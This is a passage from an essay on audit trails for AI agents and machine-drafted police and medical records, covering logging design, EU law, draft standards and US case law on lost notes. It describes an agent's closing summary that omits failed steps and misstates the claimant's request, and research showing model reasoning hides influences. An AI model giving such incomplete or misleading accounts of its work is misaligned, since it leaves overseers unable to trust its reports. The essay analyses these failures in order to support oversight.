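Each agent needs its own identity in the log, which should also record whom the agent acted for. If both agents and the overnight billing program log in as "claims-service", nobody can tell from line 9 which one acted. The identity should cover the agent, including its model version and instructions, and the particular run, because the insurer may have a hundred copies of the claims agent working at once. To treat an entry as the insurer's own assertion, a court would need to know that the agent worked for the insurer and not, say, for an outside repair company with access to the file. If an employee starts a run, the log should name her as the person who started it without listing the agent's actions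 as hers. The drug factory's trail made that mistake when it recorded a chatbot's report as the technician's entry.

The program that carries out the tool calls should write the log, because every request and result passes through it. A model told to log everything it does may fail to do so. The program should write one entry before it carries out a request and another when the result comes back. If the system crashes in between, the log will show that someone has to check whether the request was carried out.

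This works less well for an agent that can write and run its own code, because the program can then detect that the code ran, but not necessarily which files it opened. The claims database, phone system and mail server should therefore keep their own logs that include the run's identifier. An auditor can then compare these logs with the agent's, and a change in the database with no matching line in the agent's log would show that the agent's log is incomplete.

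Every delegated step needs a reference to its parent, the step that delegated it, because the order of events is not enough to link the two. If the call agent receives 1,800 questions an hour and spends ten seconds on each, it is working on an average of five at once (1,800 × 10 ÷ 3,600), so a transcript opened at 09:15:12 could belong to any of about five claims. The parent reference links the transcript to line 3, which links it to the claimant's email.

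A parent reference shows who asked for a step, but not what information went into it. Line 9's parent is line 1, yet the status depended on the email, the call agent's answer and the rejected "on hold". The simplest way to record that information is to save the full text the model was working from when it generated the request. Apart from what the model learned in training, only that text could have affected the result.

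Refused and failed actions should stay in the log, even if engineers regard them as clutter once the task has finished. Lines 4, 7 and 8 explain most of what went wrong here. An action that never happened can also matter. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, defines events to include an expected change "which does not occur". Under that definition, the insurer could log that it changed the claim's status without receiving the claimant's confirmation.

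The agent should not be able to change the log. An agent with broad permissions might delete records of failed attempts while tidying up after a task, without intending to hide anything. A second IETF draft, AGTP-LOG, has the platform that runs the log sign each statement, so an agent can't forge its own log entries without the platform's key. The logging program should also keep outside text separate from its own fields. If a dishonest claimant sent an email containing a line that looked like a log entry, the program should store that line as part of the email's content.

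These measures don't protect the log from the insurer, which runs the platform and may hold the key. Emirdag (2026), in *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, objects that the operator can change such logs and that no third party vouches for them. Emirdag says courts and insurers, among others, need evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's cooperation, and proposes that an independent custodian hold a record of each execution. Sending a hash of the log outside the company each night would cost less but only partly solve the problem.

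Finally, each entry an agent makes should include a pointer to the log line it came from. In an insurer's claim file, for example, "withdrawn" would appear with a run identifier and "line 9". A records clerk preparing the file for court three years later may not know that the engineering team kept a separate log, but with the pointer she would. The insurer should keep the log for as long as the claim file, because the engineering team may otherwise delete it after a month. The pointer also helps the manager who has to certify the entry as a business record, since he can check the log to see whether a person ever looked at the entry.

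### Checking the agent's own account

Line 10, "Status updated as the claimant requested", is the only line a busy supervisor is likely to read. It leaves out the refused recording, the rejected status and the failed email, and it wrongly implies that the claimant requested a withdrawal.

The model generates its closing message in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing ensures that the message mentions every failed step. The insurer could instruct the claims agent to report any obstacle, but would still need the other nine lines to check whether the instruction worked.

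The log should still include the closing message, because it shows what the insurer's staff learned about the run. A supervisor who saw only line 10 had little reason to step in. If the message had mentioned the failed email and she had ignored it, the insurer would have a harder time calling the entry an honest mistake.

Many models also generate reasoning text before they answer. Suppose the text before line 9 reads, "'On hold' isn't available, so 'withdrawn' is the closest status." This seems to explain the entry, and line 7 supports it. But the model also generated this reasoning, which may leave out what caused the result.

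In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

The reasoning text is better evidence of what information the agent had than of what didn't influence its answer. If the text before line 9 quotes the claimant's words "for now", the insurer can't argue that the agent never had them. But the leading question in line 3 may have influenced the answer even if the text doesn't mention it.

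If the insurer had saved the question and the transcript, an expert could test that influence with repeated runs, like those that might help explain "into" in the police report. The expert would run the call agent many times with the original question and the same number of times with "What did the claimant say about the water damage?" If "withdraw" appeared far more often in the first set of answers, the wording of the question would be the likely cause. That would be much stronger evidence than the model's own explanation.

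The insurer should probably keep the reasoning text for any run that changes a record, and store it separately from the lines that show what the agent did. Model providers often return only a summary of the reasoning. When they do, the log should label it as a summary, because it is also machine-written and could be wrong.

### What European law requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help its provider and users to monitor it. Article 19 requires providers to keep any logs under their control, and paragraph 6 of *Article 26* requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other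 law provides otherwise.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. They cover a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company could launch a system in November 2027 and never have to follow the logging rules if it left the design unchanged.

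The storm claim would probably fall outside them even if the insurer were European. According to EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, the high-risk uses in insurance are risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) use the same category. An agent that handles storm damage claims does neither, and a health insurer could argue the same about its own claims agent.

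If Article 12 did apply, the claimant might still not learn from the log where "withdraw" came from. The article lists the required contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, what must be logged depends on what is relevant to the purposes of logging.

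The CEN draft interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability of the authorities or the provider to verify that a system was working as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. Both agents in the storm claim were doing what the insurer had built them to do, so a log could pass this test without containing the question in line 3.

Six months is also short for a dispute. The claimant might not learn that the insurer considers her claim withdrawn until it refuses to pay, and she might not sue until a year after that. The CEN draft requires the provider of a system that could cause irreversible harm to arrange for logs to last until someone can identify and attribute the harm. But the draft counts property damage as harm only when it can injure people's health or interfere with their fundamental rights, so a ruined ceiling may not qualify.

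Companies may struggle even with the minimum. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most mid-market companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the records they need. A pointer from the claim file to the log would help with retrieval.

### Standards for the log itself

Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially listed, are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. By 21 October 2026 only one such standard for AI had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Two standards on logging are in progress. The CEN draft went out for comment in May 2026 and builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached the final-draft stage by June (Smith, 2026, *Two standards,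 one architecture*). Their planned publication dates are 30 May and 14 June 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply.

The draft of that international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), allows a log entry to include a time, an identifier for whatever produced it, an event type code, the content and a severity level. The draft mentions handoffs between AI systems as a source of information, which would cover lines 3 and 6. The draft also covers failures. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists the failed operation, any retries, fallbacks and escalation among the details that logs must capture. Lines 7 and 8 are events of this kind.

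However, the ISO/IEC draft leaves much of the log's design to the company. The insurer would choose which events to log according to risk, and would have to make entries traceable to one another only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. An insurer that considered only the risk of paying too much might decide that wrongly withdrawn claims didn't need a full log. The draft does require the technical documentation to include the reasons for the criteria used to choose events, so a lawyer could ask for those reasons and compare them with what went wrong.

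OpenTelemetry is closer to what engineers already use. It is an open-source project that gives programs a common format for monitoring data, and its conventions for generative AI set standard names for model calls, agent runs and tool calls. In OpenTelemetry, a span is a timed operation, not a stretch of text. All the spans in one task share a trace identifier. Each span also has its own identifier and can record its parent's, so the parent column in the ten-line log takes almost no extra work.

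The conventions are meant for finding out why software is slow or broken. The 2025 version, which was still in development, advised against recording prompts and outputs by default. Under that default, the insurer's engineers would see that the claims agent called the call agent at 09:15:09 and got an answer ten seconds later, but not that the question contained "withdraw". Engineers also often save only a sample of these traces to reduce costs, which is sensible for measuring delays but can discard evidence.

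Several individual drafts submitted to the IETF propose log formats specifically for agents. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) would require each record to include the agent's identity, the action type, the outcome and a trust level, and would link the records in a hash chain, with optional digital signatures. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for the messages an agent exchanges in a session. Anyone can submit an individual draft, which has no formal standing and lapses after about six months unless its author renews it. The versions by Birkholz and colleagues and by Emirdag, and the AGTP-LOG draft, had all passed their printed expiry dates by the end of November 2026.

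The table compares what each would contribute to the storm claim.

| Rule or format | What it would contribute | What the claimant's lawyer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, *Article 12* | Probably nothing, because home claims seem to be outside its scope | The whole log |
| ISO/IEC draft | Failed and retried actions, handoffs between agents, and links between lines where risk calls for them | Any lines the insurer judged too low-risk to keep |
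| OpenTelemetry conventions | The time and parent of each step | The wording of the question and answer, unless the insurer chose to record it |
| Birkholz and colleagues | The messages in lines 3, 6 and 10 | The claims database's own log, to confirm what changed |
| Sharif | Each agent's identity, action and outcome, in a hash chain | A copy of the final hash from outside the insurer |
| AGTP-LOG, an IETF draft | Entries that the agents couldn't have forged | Assurance that the insurer, if it ran the log, didn't change them |
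| Emirdag | A record that somebody other than the insurer holds | Evidence that the insurer submitted every run |

An insurer could combine the formats by using OpenTelemetry's identifiers, turning on the recording of message text for every run that changes a claim, and depositing the hashes with someone else. None of this requires a finished standard, though an insurer that waits for one could fairly tell a court in 2027 that no agreed practice existed when its agents wrote the entry.

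## What are the arguments against keeping everything?

Even with a finished standard, an insurer might prefer not to keep full logs of its AI agents. The logs cost money to manage, a claimant's lawyer can demand them, and they contain conversations that the participants may want deleted. Police departments and hospitals object to saving drafts for similar reasons, and some of their objections are good.

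### Storing the trail and reading it

A 20-minute recording of the street stop would take up 600 MB at 4 megabits per second, a plausible rate for high-definition video. The rest of the trail is text, which takes up about six bytes per word.

| Item | Size in bytes |
|---|---|
| Ten drafts of 500 words | 30,000 |
| Transcript of 3,000 words | 18,000 |
| Instructions and officer's notes, 2,000 words | 12,000 |
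| 2,000 logged edits of 100 bytes | 200,000 |
| Total | 260,000 |

The total, 0.26 MB, is less than a two-thousandth the size of the video, and few officers would generate ten drafts. According to EFF, the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found at least 3,000 Draft One reports from a four-month period, which works out to about 9,000 a year. The trails for a year's reports would take up 2.3 GB, as much as 78 minutes of video.

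Saving the model's full input for every request makes an AI agent's log bigger. A run of ten requests with 20,000 words each would take up 1.2 MB, and a million such runs would take up 1.2 TB, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.

Reading the trails costs much more. If an employee spent 15 minutes checking each of the 9,000 trails for private information before releasing it, the work would take 2,250 hours a year, more than one full-time job. But in most cases, no lawyer ever disputes a sentence. If lawyers asked for a tenth of the trails, the work would take 225 hours, and a comparison program could show the reader which sentences changed.

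In *United States v. Peter Vella* (1977), the US government similarly told the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, that preserving FBI agents' rough interview notes was an unnecessary burden and that the resources could be better used. The court required agents to keep the notes anyway. Somebody had to file those paper notes, whereas software can file a machine draft automatically. The burden is therefore a poor reason not to save a trail, though it is a good reason not to review every one.

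### Is a machine draft like an officer's notes?

Axon's main reason for not saving drafts was legal. A senior product manager told a roundtable that the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors, or leave extra copies "floating around". A colleague compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report she types. EFF, which quotes both men, replies that Draft One adds a second author, so there are two records to keep. Axon now offers a setting that saves the original draft, but departments outside California can generally leave it off, so the comparison still matters.

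American courts have argued for decades about a similar problem, whether agents may throw away their notes after writing a formal report. In *Killian v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court considered an FBI agent's notes of a witness's expenses. The government said the agent had copied the figures onto receipts and destroyed the notes. The Court held that destroying them would have violated nobody's rights if he had made them only to copy the figures onto the receipts and had destroyed them in good faith, in line with normal practice.

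The Ninth Circuit was stricter in *United States v. Harris* (1976). An FBI agent had interviewed a man suspected of telephoning a bomb threat, written a formal report and discarded his rough notes, as FBI policy required. The court ordered the FBI to keep such notes in future, because judges, not investigators, decide what the defence may see. It also quoted another court's point that a defendant who suspects an omission can usually prove it only with the notes themselves. But it upheld the conviction because the agent's testimony had, if anything, helped Harris.

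In 1983 the Third Circuit extended the duty to rough drafts of agents' reports, the closest any of these cases comes to a machine draft. But a defendant may gain little from the duty. In *United States v. Ramos* (1994), two Philadelphia police officers working with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had destroyed their notes of interviews with cooperating witnesses. The court criticised the DEA for not training them but upheld the convictions, because the officers had acted in good faith and the defendants could only speculate about what the notes contained.

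According to the law review article *Interview Notes of Government Agents Under the Jencks Act*, most courts that had considered the question did not read the Act as requiring the government to keep rough notes. The Act also binds only federal prosecutors, and most cases that begin with a street stop go to state court.

The word-processor comparison is somewhat persuasive. Courts worry about rough notes because notes are often the earliest account of an interview. In the street stop, the earliest account is the recording. If the recording survives, a prosecutor could fairly argue that the draft adds nothing about what the man did.

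But unlike a machine draft, rough notes come from the person who signs the report. *United States v. Carrasco*, another 1976 case, which the Ninth Circuit discussed in *Harris*, may be a closer comparison. An agent copied information from a key witness's handwritten diary into his report and then destroyed the diary. He believed he had included everything of substance, but the trial revealed omissions. The court held that good faith did not ordinarily excuse the loss.

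The comparison with a witness also fails, because the software never saw the stop and has no memory of it. Its draft is more like a write-up by a colleague who has only heard the recording. If a sergeant had written that text and the officer had copied six of his sentences, nobody would call his text her notes. The draft is therefore a separate account of the recording. It is poor evidence of where the man's hand went, but good evidence of how the word "into" ended up in the report.

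The Jencks Act would probably require a federal prosecutor to hand over the officer's recorded remarks about the stop, because it covers a "substantially verbatim" recording of what a witness said. The sentences she approved would also count as hers, but the deleted one about the phone probably would not. *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the defendant, whoever wrote it, but they can't disclose a draft that nobody saved.

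### Lost evidence and bad faith

In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court considered evidence that the police had lost before anyone knew what it would show. Youngblood had been convicted of abducting and assaulting a ten-year-old boy. The police had failed to refrigerate the boy's clothing, and experts testified that tests on properly stored samples might have cleared Youngblood. The Court held that losing potentially useful evidence doesn't violate a defendant's right to due process unless he can show that the police acted in bad faith. Bad faith depends on whether the police knew, when they lost the evidence, that it could help him.

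Under *Youngblood*'s bad-faith test, a department is safer if it never saves machine drafts than if it saves them and loses some. An officer who reads "The man said he was getting his phone" in a draft and then destroys the only copy might have acted in bad faith. But if the software discards every draft when the browser tab closes, nobody has decided anything about this case, and the man will find bad faith almost impossible to show. This is a strong argument for a first-draft rule like California's, under which the reason for deleting a draft doesn't matter.

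An instruction to the jury is a weak substitute for lost evidence. The trial judge told Youngblood's jurors that they could infer that the lost evidence would have hurt the prosecution, but they convicted him anyway. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result but not the bad-faith rule, took their verdict as a sign that the lost evidence probably would not have helped him. In 2000, DNA tests on surviving evidence cleared Youngblood.

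Stevens also reasoned that the police had at least as much interest as the accused in preserving the samples, since they were still looking for the attacker. That is less true of a machine draft, because it can contradict the officer once she has signed her report. Police still have some interest in keeping it, though, because without a saved draft, as EFF points out, an officer whose testimony conflicts with her report could say "the AI wrote that", and that would be hard to disprove.

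### Logs that a company might not want

A cautious lawyer might tell the insurer in the storm claim that its log is a risk because it accurately records the rejected "on hold" request, which the claimant might otherwise never learn about.

US federal civil courts deal with lost electronic evidence under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule covers information that a party should have preserved because a lawsuit was under way or reasonably foreseeable. If the insurer deletes its recordings after 90 days and the claimant first complains in the fifth month, the rule doesn't apply. If she threatens to sue in the sixth week, the insurer has to stop the deletion.

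If it doesn't stop, the judge would first consider whether the claimant could get the same information elsewhere, perhaps from a transcript. If she couldn't, and the loss had harmed her case, the judge could order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". The drafters' note, reprinted in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)*, gives the example of excluding evidence that the lost information might have contradicted, which here would be the entry that she "agreed to withdraw".

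A judge can tell jurors to presume that the recording was unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the insurer, only after a finding that the insurer meant to deprive her of the evidence. Carelessness isn't enough, because the drafters reasoned that evidence lost that way might have favoured either side.

Companies have little reason to fear severe penalties if they keep logs and a few go missing. Rule 37(e) requires reasonable steps, not perfection, and under its committee note, a company that breaks its own retention policy hasn't necessarily breached a duty in the lawsuit. Their fear that an accurate log will help the opponent is justified. The log can also help an insurer, but customers mostly dispute entries that look wrong. An insurer might decide that it gains more by deleting its logs, and the rule doesn't require anyone to create them. Only a law, a regulator or a contract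 would change that decision.

### What happened to ChatGPT's logs

The best-known dispute over AI logs arose from *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), she wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement.

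OpenAI's broad duty to preserve data lasted about four and a half months. An agreement the judge approved in October let OpenAI resume normal deletion from 26 September. It still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue preserving the output of certain accounts. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan conclude that courts will order broad preservation at first and narrow the duty when a company documents the costs and privacy problems.

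Saved logs then became evidence on a large scale. In November 2025 the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that OpenAI had failed to explain how users' privacy was at risk when a court order protected the material. In March 2026 she added 88 million output logs from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). In July the publishers asked for sanctions and accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*).

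A police department is unlikely to face demands on this scale over one street stop. The publishers needed a very large sample because ChatGPT's answers were the alleged infringement. A software vendor that stored the drafts of several hundred departments would be more exposed, because someone suing over a fault in the product could ask for every draft. This is another reason for departments to keep their own trails.

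### Can prompts be privileged?

Some prompts are confidential. Attorney-client privilege protects communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material that people prepare because they expect litigation.

The International Bar Association's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split* describes two rulings from 10 February 2026 that reached different results. In *United States v. Heppner*, a New York court held that neither protection covered documents a criminal defendant had generated with a public AI tool. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan court protected the ChatGPT queries and answers of a woman suing without a lawyer. It reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so using one is not like showing the material to an opponent. A Colorado court agreed in March, in *Morgan v. V2X*, according to the NDNY Federal Court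 Bar Association's *Gen AI functions as an interlocutor*.

The two February rulings may conflict less than they seem to. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* reads both as applications of existing law, under which a client's own papers aren't work product unless a lawyer directed their preparation. Warner had no lawyer and was preparing her own case.

Neither protection would usually cover the prompts behind an ordinary record. The street-stop report and the storm-claim entry are routine paperwork, and nobody was seeking legal advice when the software wrote them. But the insurer's lawyers might later use the same AI system to assess the claim, and separating their prompts from the agents' in a shared log would be slow and expensive. Giving the lawyers their own account would avoid that.

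Failing to keep prompts can also cause trouble. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2 December 2026) describes a federal district judge's ruling on an expert witness whose team had used AI prompts to choose which documents she would review. The judge held that Rule 26 required disclosure of the prompts because they were part of the basis for her opinions, but the team had no complete record of the prompts.

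### Bystanders, patients and staff

Privacy is a harder objection to answer, because the people affected often have no part in the dispute. A body camera records whoever is nearby, and a transcript makes their words searchable. A recording of a doctor's appointment might include a patient's wife describing her own illness.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations should collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a principle known as data minimisation, and should not keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. The GDPR allows exceptions for legal claims, but the mere possibility of a lawsuit is a poor reason to keep every recording forever. A separate directive sets similar principles for European police, but its Article 25 also requires automated systems to log when someone collects, alters, consults, discloses or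 erases personal data.

A saved draft can harm the person it describes. Dr Sugimoto's software mistakenly noted intravenous drug use in a draft. If it had saved that draft in the patient's main file, the next doctor might have read it even after Sugimoto corrected the final version. Deleting the draft would prevent this, but if the error had already spread to another hospital, Sugimoto would lose his proof of where it came from.

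Edit histories also expose staff. A log that shows the officer deleted a sentence at 22:48 can also show how fast she types, when she stopped working and how her pace compares with her colleagues'. A supervisor could rank officers by how much they change their drafts, and officers might then change words that didn't need changing to improve their scores.

The trail doesn't need to record each keystroke. The software could save the text whenever she finishes changing a sentence, which would show what she added and removed. This would lose the typing rhythm that helps to detect a program operating her keyboard, but that loss seems acceptable for most departments. Letting supervisors open an individual's history only for a dispute or a defined audit would address much of the remaining concern.

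### Would people switch to a chatbot that keeps no log?

Logging everything could lead officers who dislike being watched to draft reports with a chatbot on their own phones, leaving the department with less evidence than before. This worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The officer in *R v Gibson* used Copilot, which shows that officers can turn to general chatbots but not that logging makes them do so.

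Some people in policing dislike outside scrutiny. After a public records request about AI-written reports, an administrator at the police department in Frederick, Colorado, emailed Axon, "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them." But nobody in the email, which EFF published, proposes avoiding the logs.

The history of rough notes suggests that people may break a retention rule simply because they don't know about it. The officers in *Ramos* destroyed their notes more than a decade after the Third Circuit had required federal agents to keep such notes. Nobody at the DEA had told them about the rule, and they weren't trying to avoid it. They had seen others destroying notes, and their own department treated notes as sensitive papers that nobody should leave lying around. Training might therefore matter as much as enforcement.

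A department could test whether full logging pushes officers toward unlogged tools by turning it on in half of its districts and comparing how many reports officers drafted with the approved software. If use fell sharply where logging was on, but reports there still read like machine drafts, the worry would be justified. A department can reduce the temptation to switch by making the logged program quicker to use than a phone and by promising not to use the log to judge typing speed.

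### Ways to keep less

The amount of storage needed is no reason to delete the text, so any limits should mainly protect privacy and reduce the cost of review. Four methods of limiting what is kept are common, and a department could combine them.

| Method | What it reduces | What the man's lawyer might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered retention: long for text, shorter for audio and detailed edit logs | Storage of video, exposure of bystanders, monitoring of staff | Parts of the recording that turn out to matter later |
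| Sealed storage | Casual reading by supervisors, colleagues or other doctors | Time, because he has to ask for access |
| Deleting the content and keeping its hash | Nearly all of the storage and most of the exposure | The text itself, unless another copy survives |
| Fixed deletion dates | Indefinite accumulation | Anything he requests too late |

The effect of tiered retention depends on which audio the department keeps. If it kept only the audio that supports a sentence in the signed report, it would delete the moment at 0:33 when the man said he was getting his phone, because the officer had removed the sentence about it. Keeping the audio for every sentence in the machine draft would save that moment, but not a remark the software left out. If a stop led to a search or an arrest, the department should probably keep the whole recording until the case ends.

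Sealed storage would work for the draft that falsely notes drug use. The hospital could encrypt the draft, keep it outside the file that doctors read, and log every request to open it. The next doctor wouldn't see the error, and the patient could still get the draft if he sued.

A hash is useful after deletion only if another copy turns up. If the vendor still had the machine draft, the department's hash could show that the vendor's copy matched the original. A hash of a short entry can also reveal the deleted text. The storm claim allowed only three statuses, so anyone with the hash could hash all three and see which one matched. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it and keeping that number secret.

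Fixed deletion dates need a sensible starting point. In *Harris*, the Ninth Circuit quoted an earlier court's suggestion that agents keep their notes until after the trial. If a stop leads to no charge, the department could keep the trail until the time limit for suing over the search, two or three years in most US states, has passed.

Deletion on a fixed date also has to pause when a dispute begins. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product, which is roughly what OpenAI's agreement eventually required. A department that files its trails by case number could pause deletion for one stop and keep deleting the rest on schedule. It would also have to notify the vendor, whose copy of the instructions may have its own deletion date.
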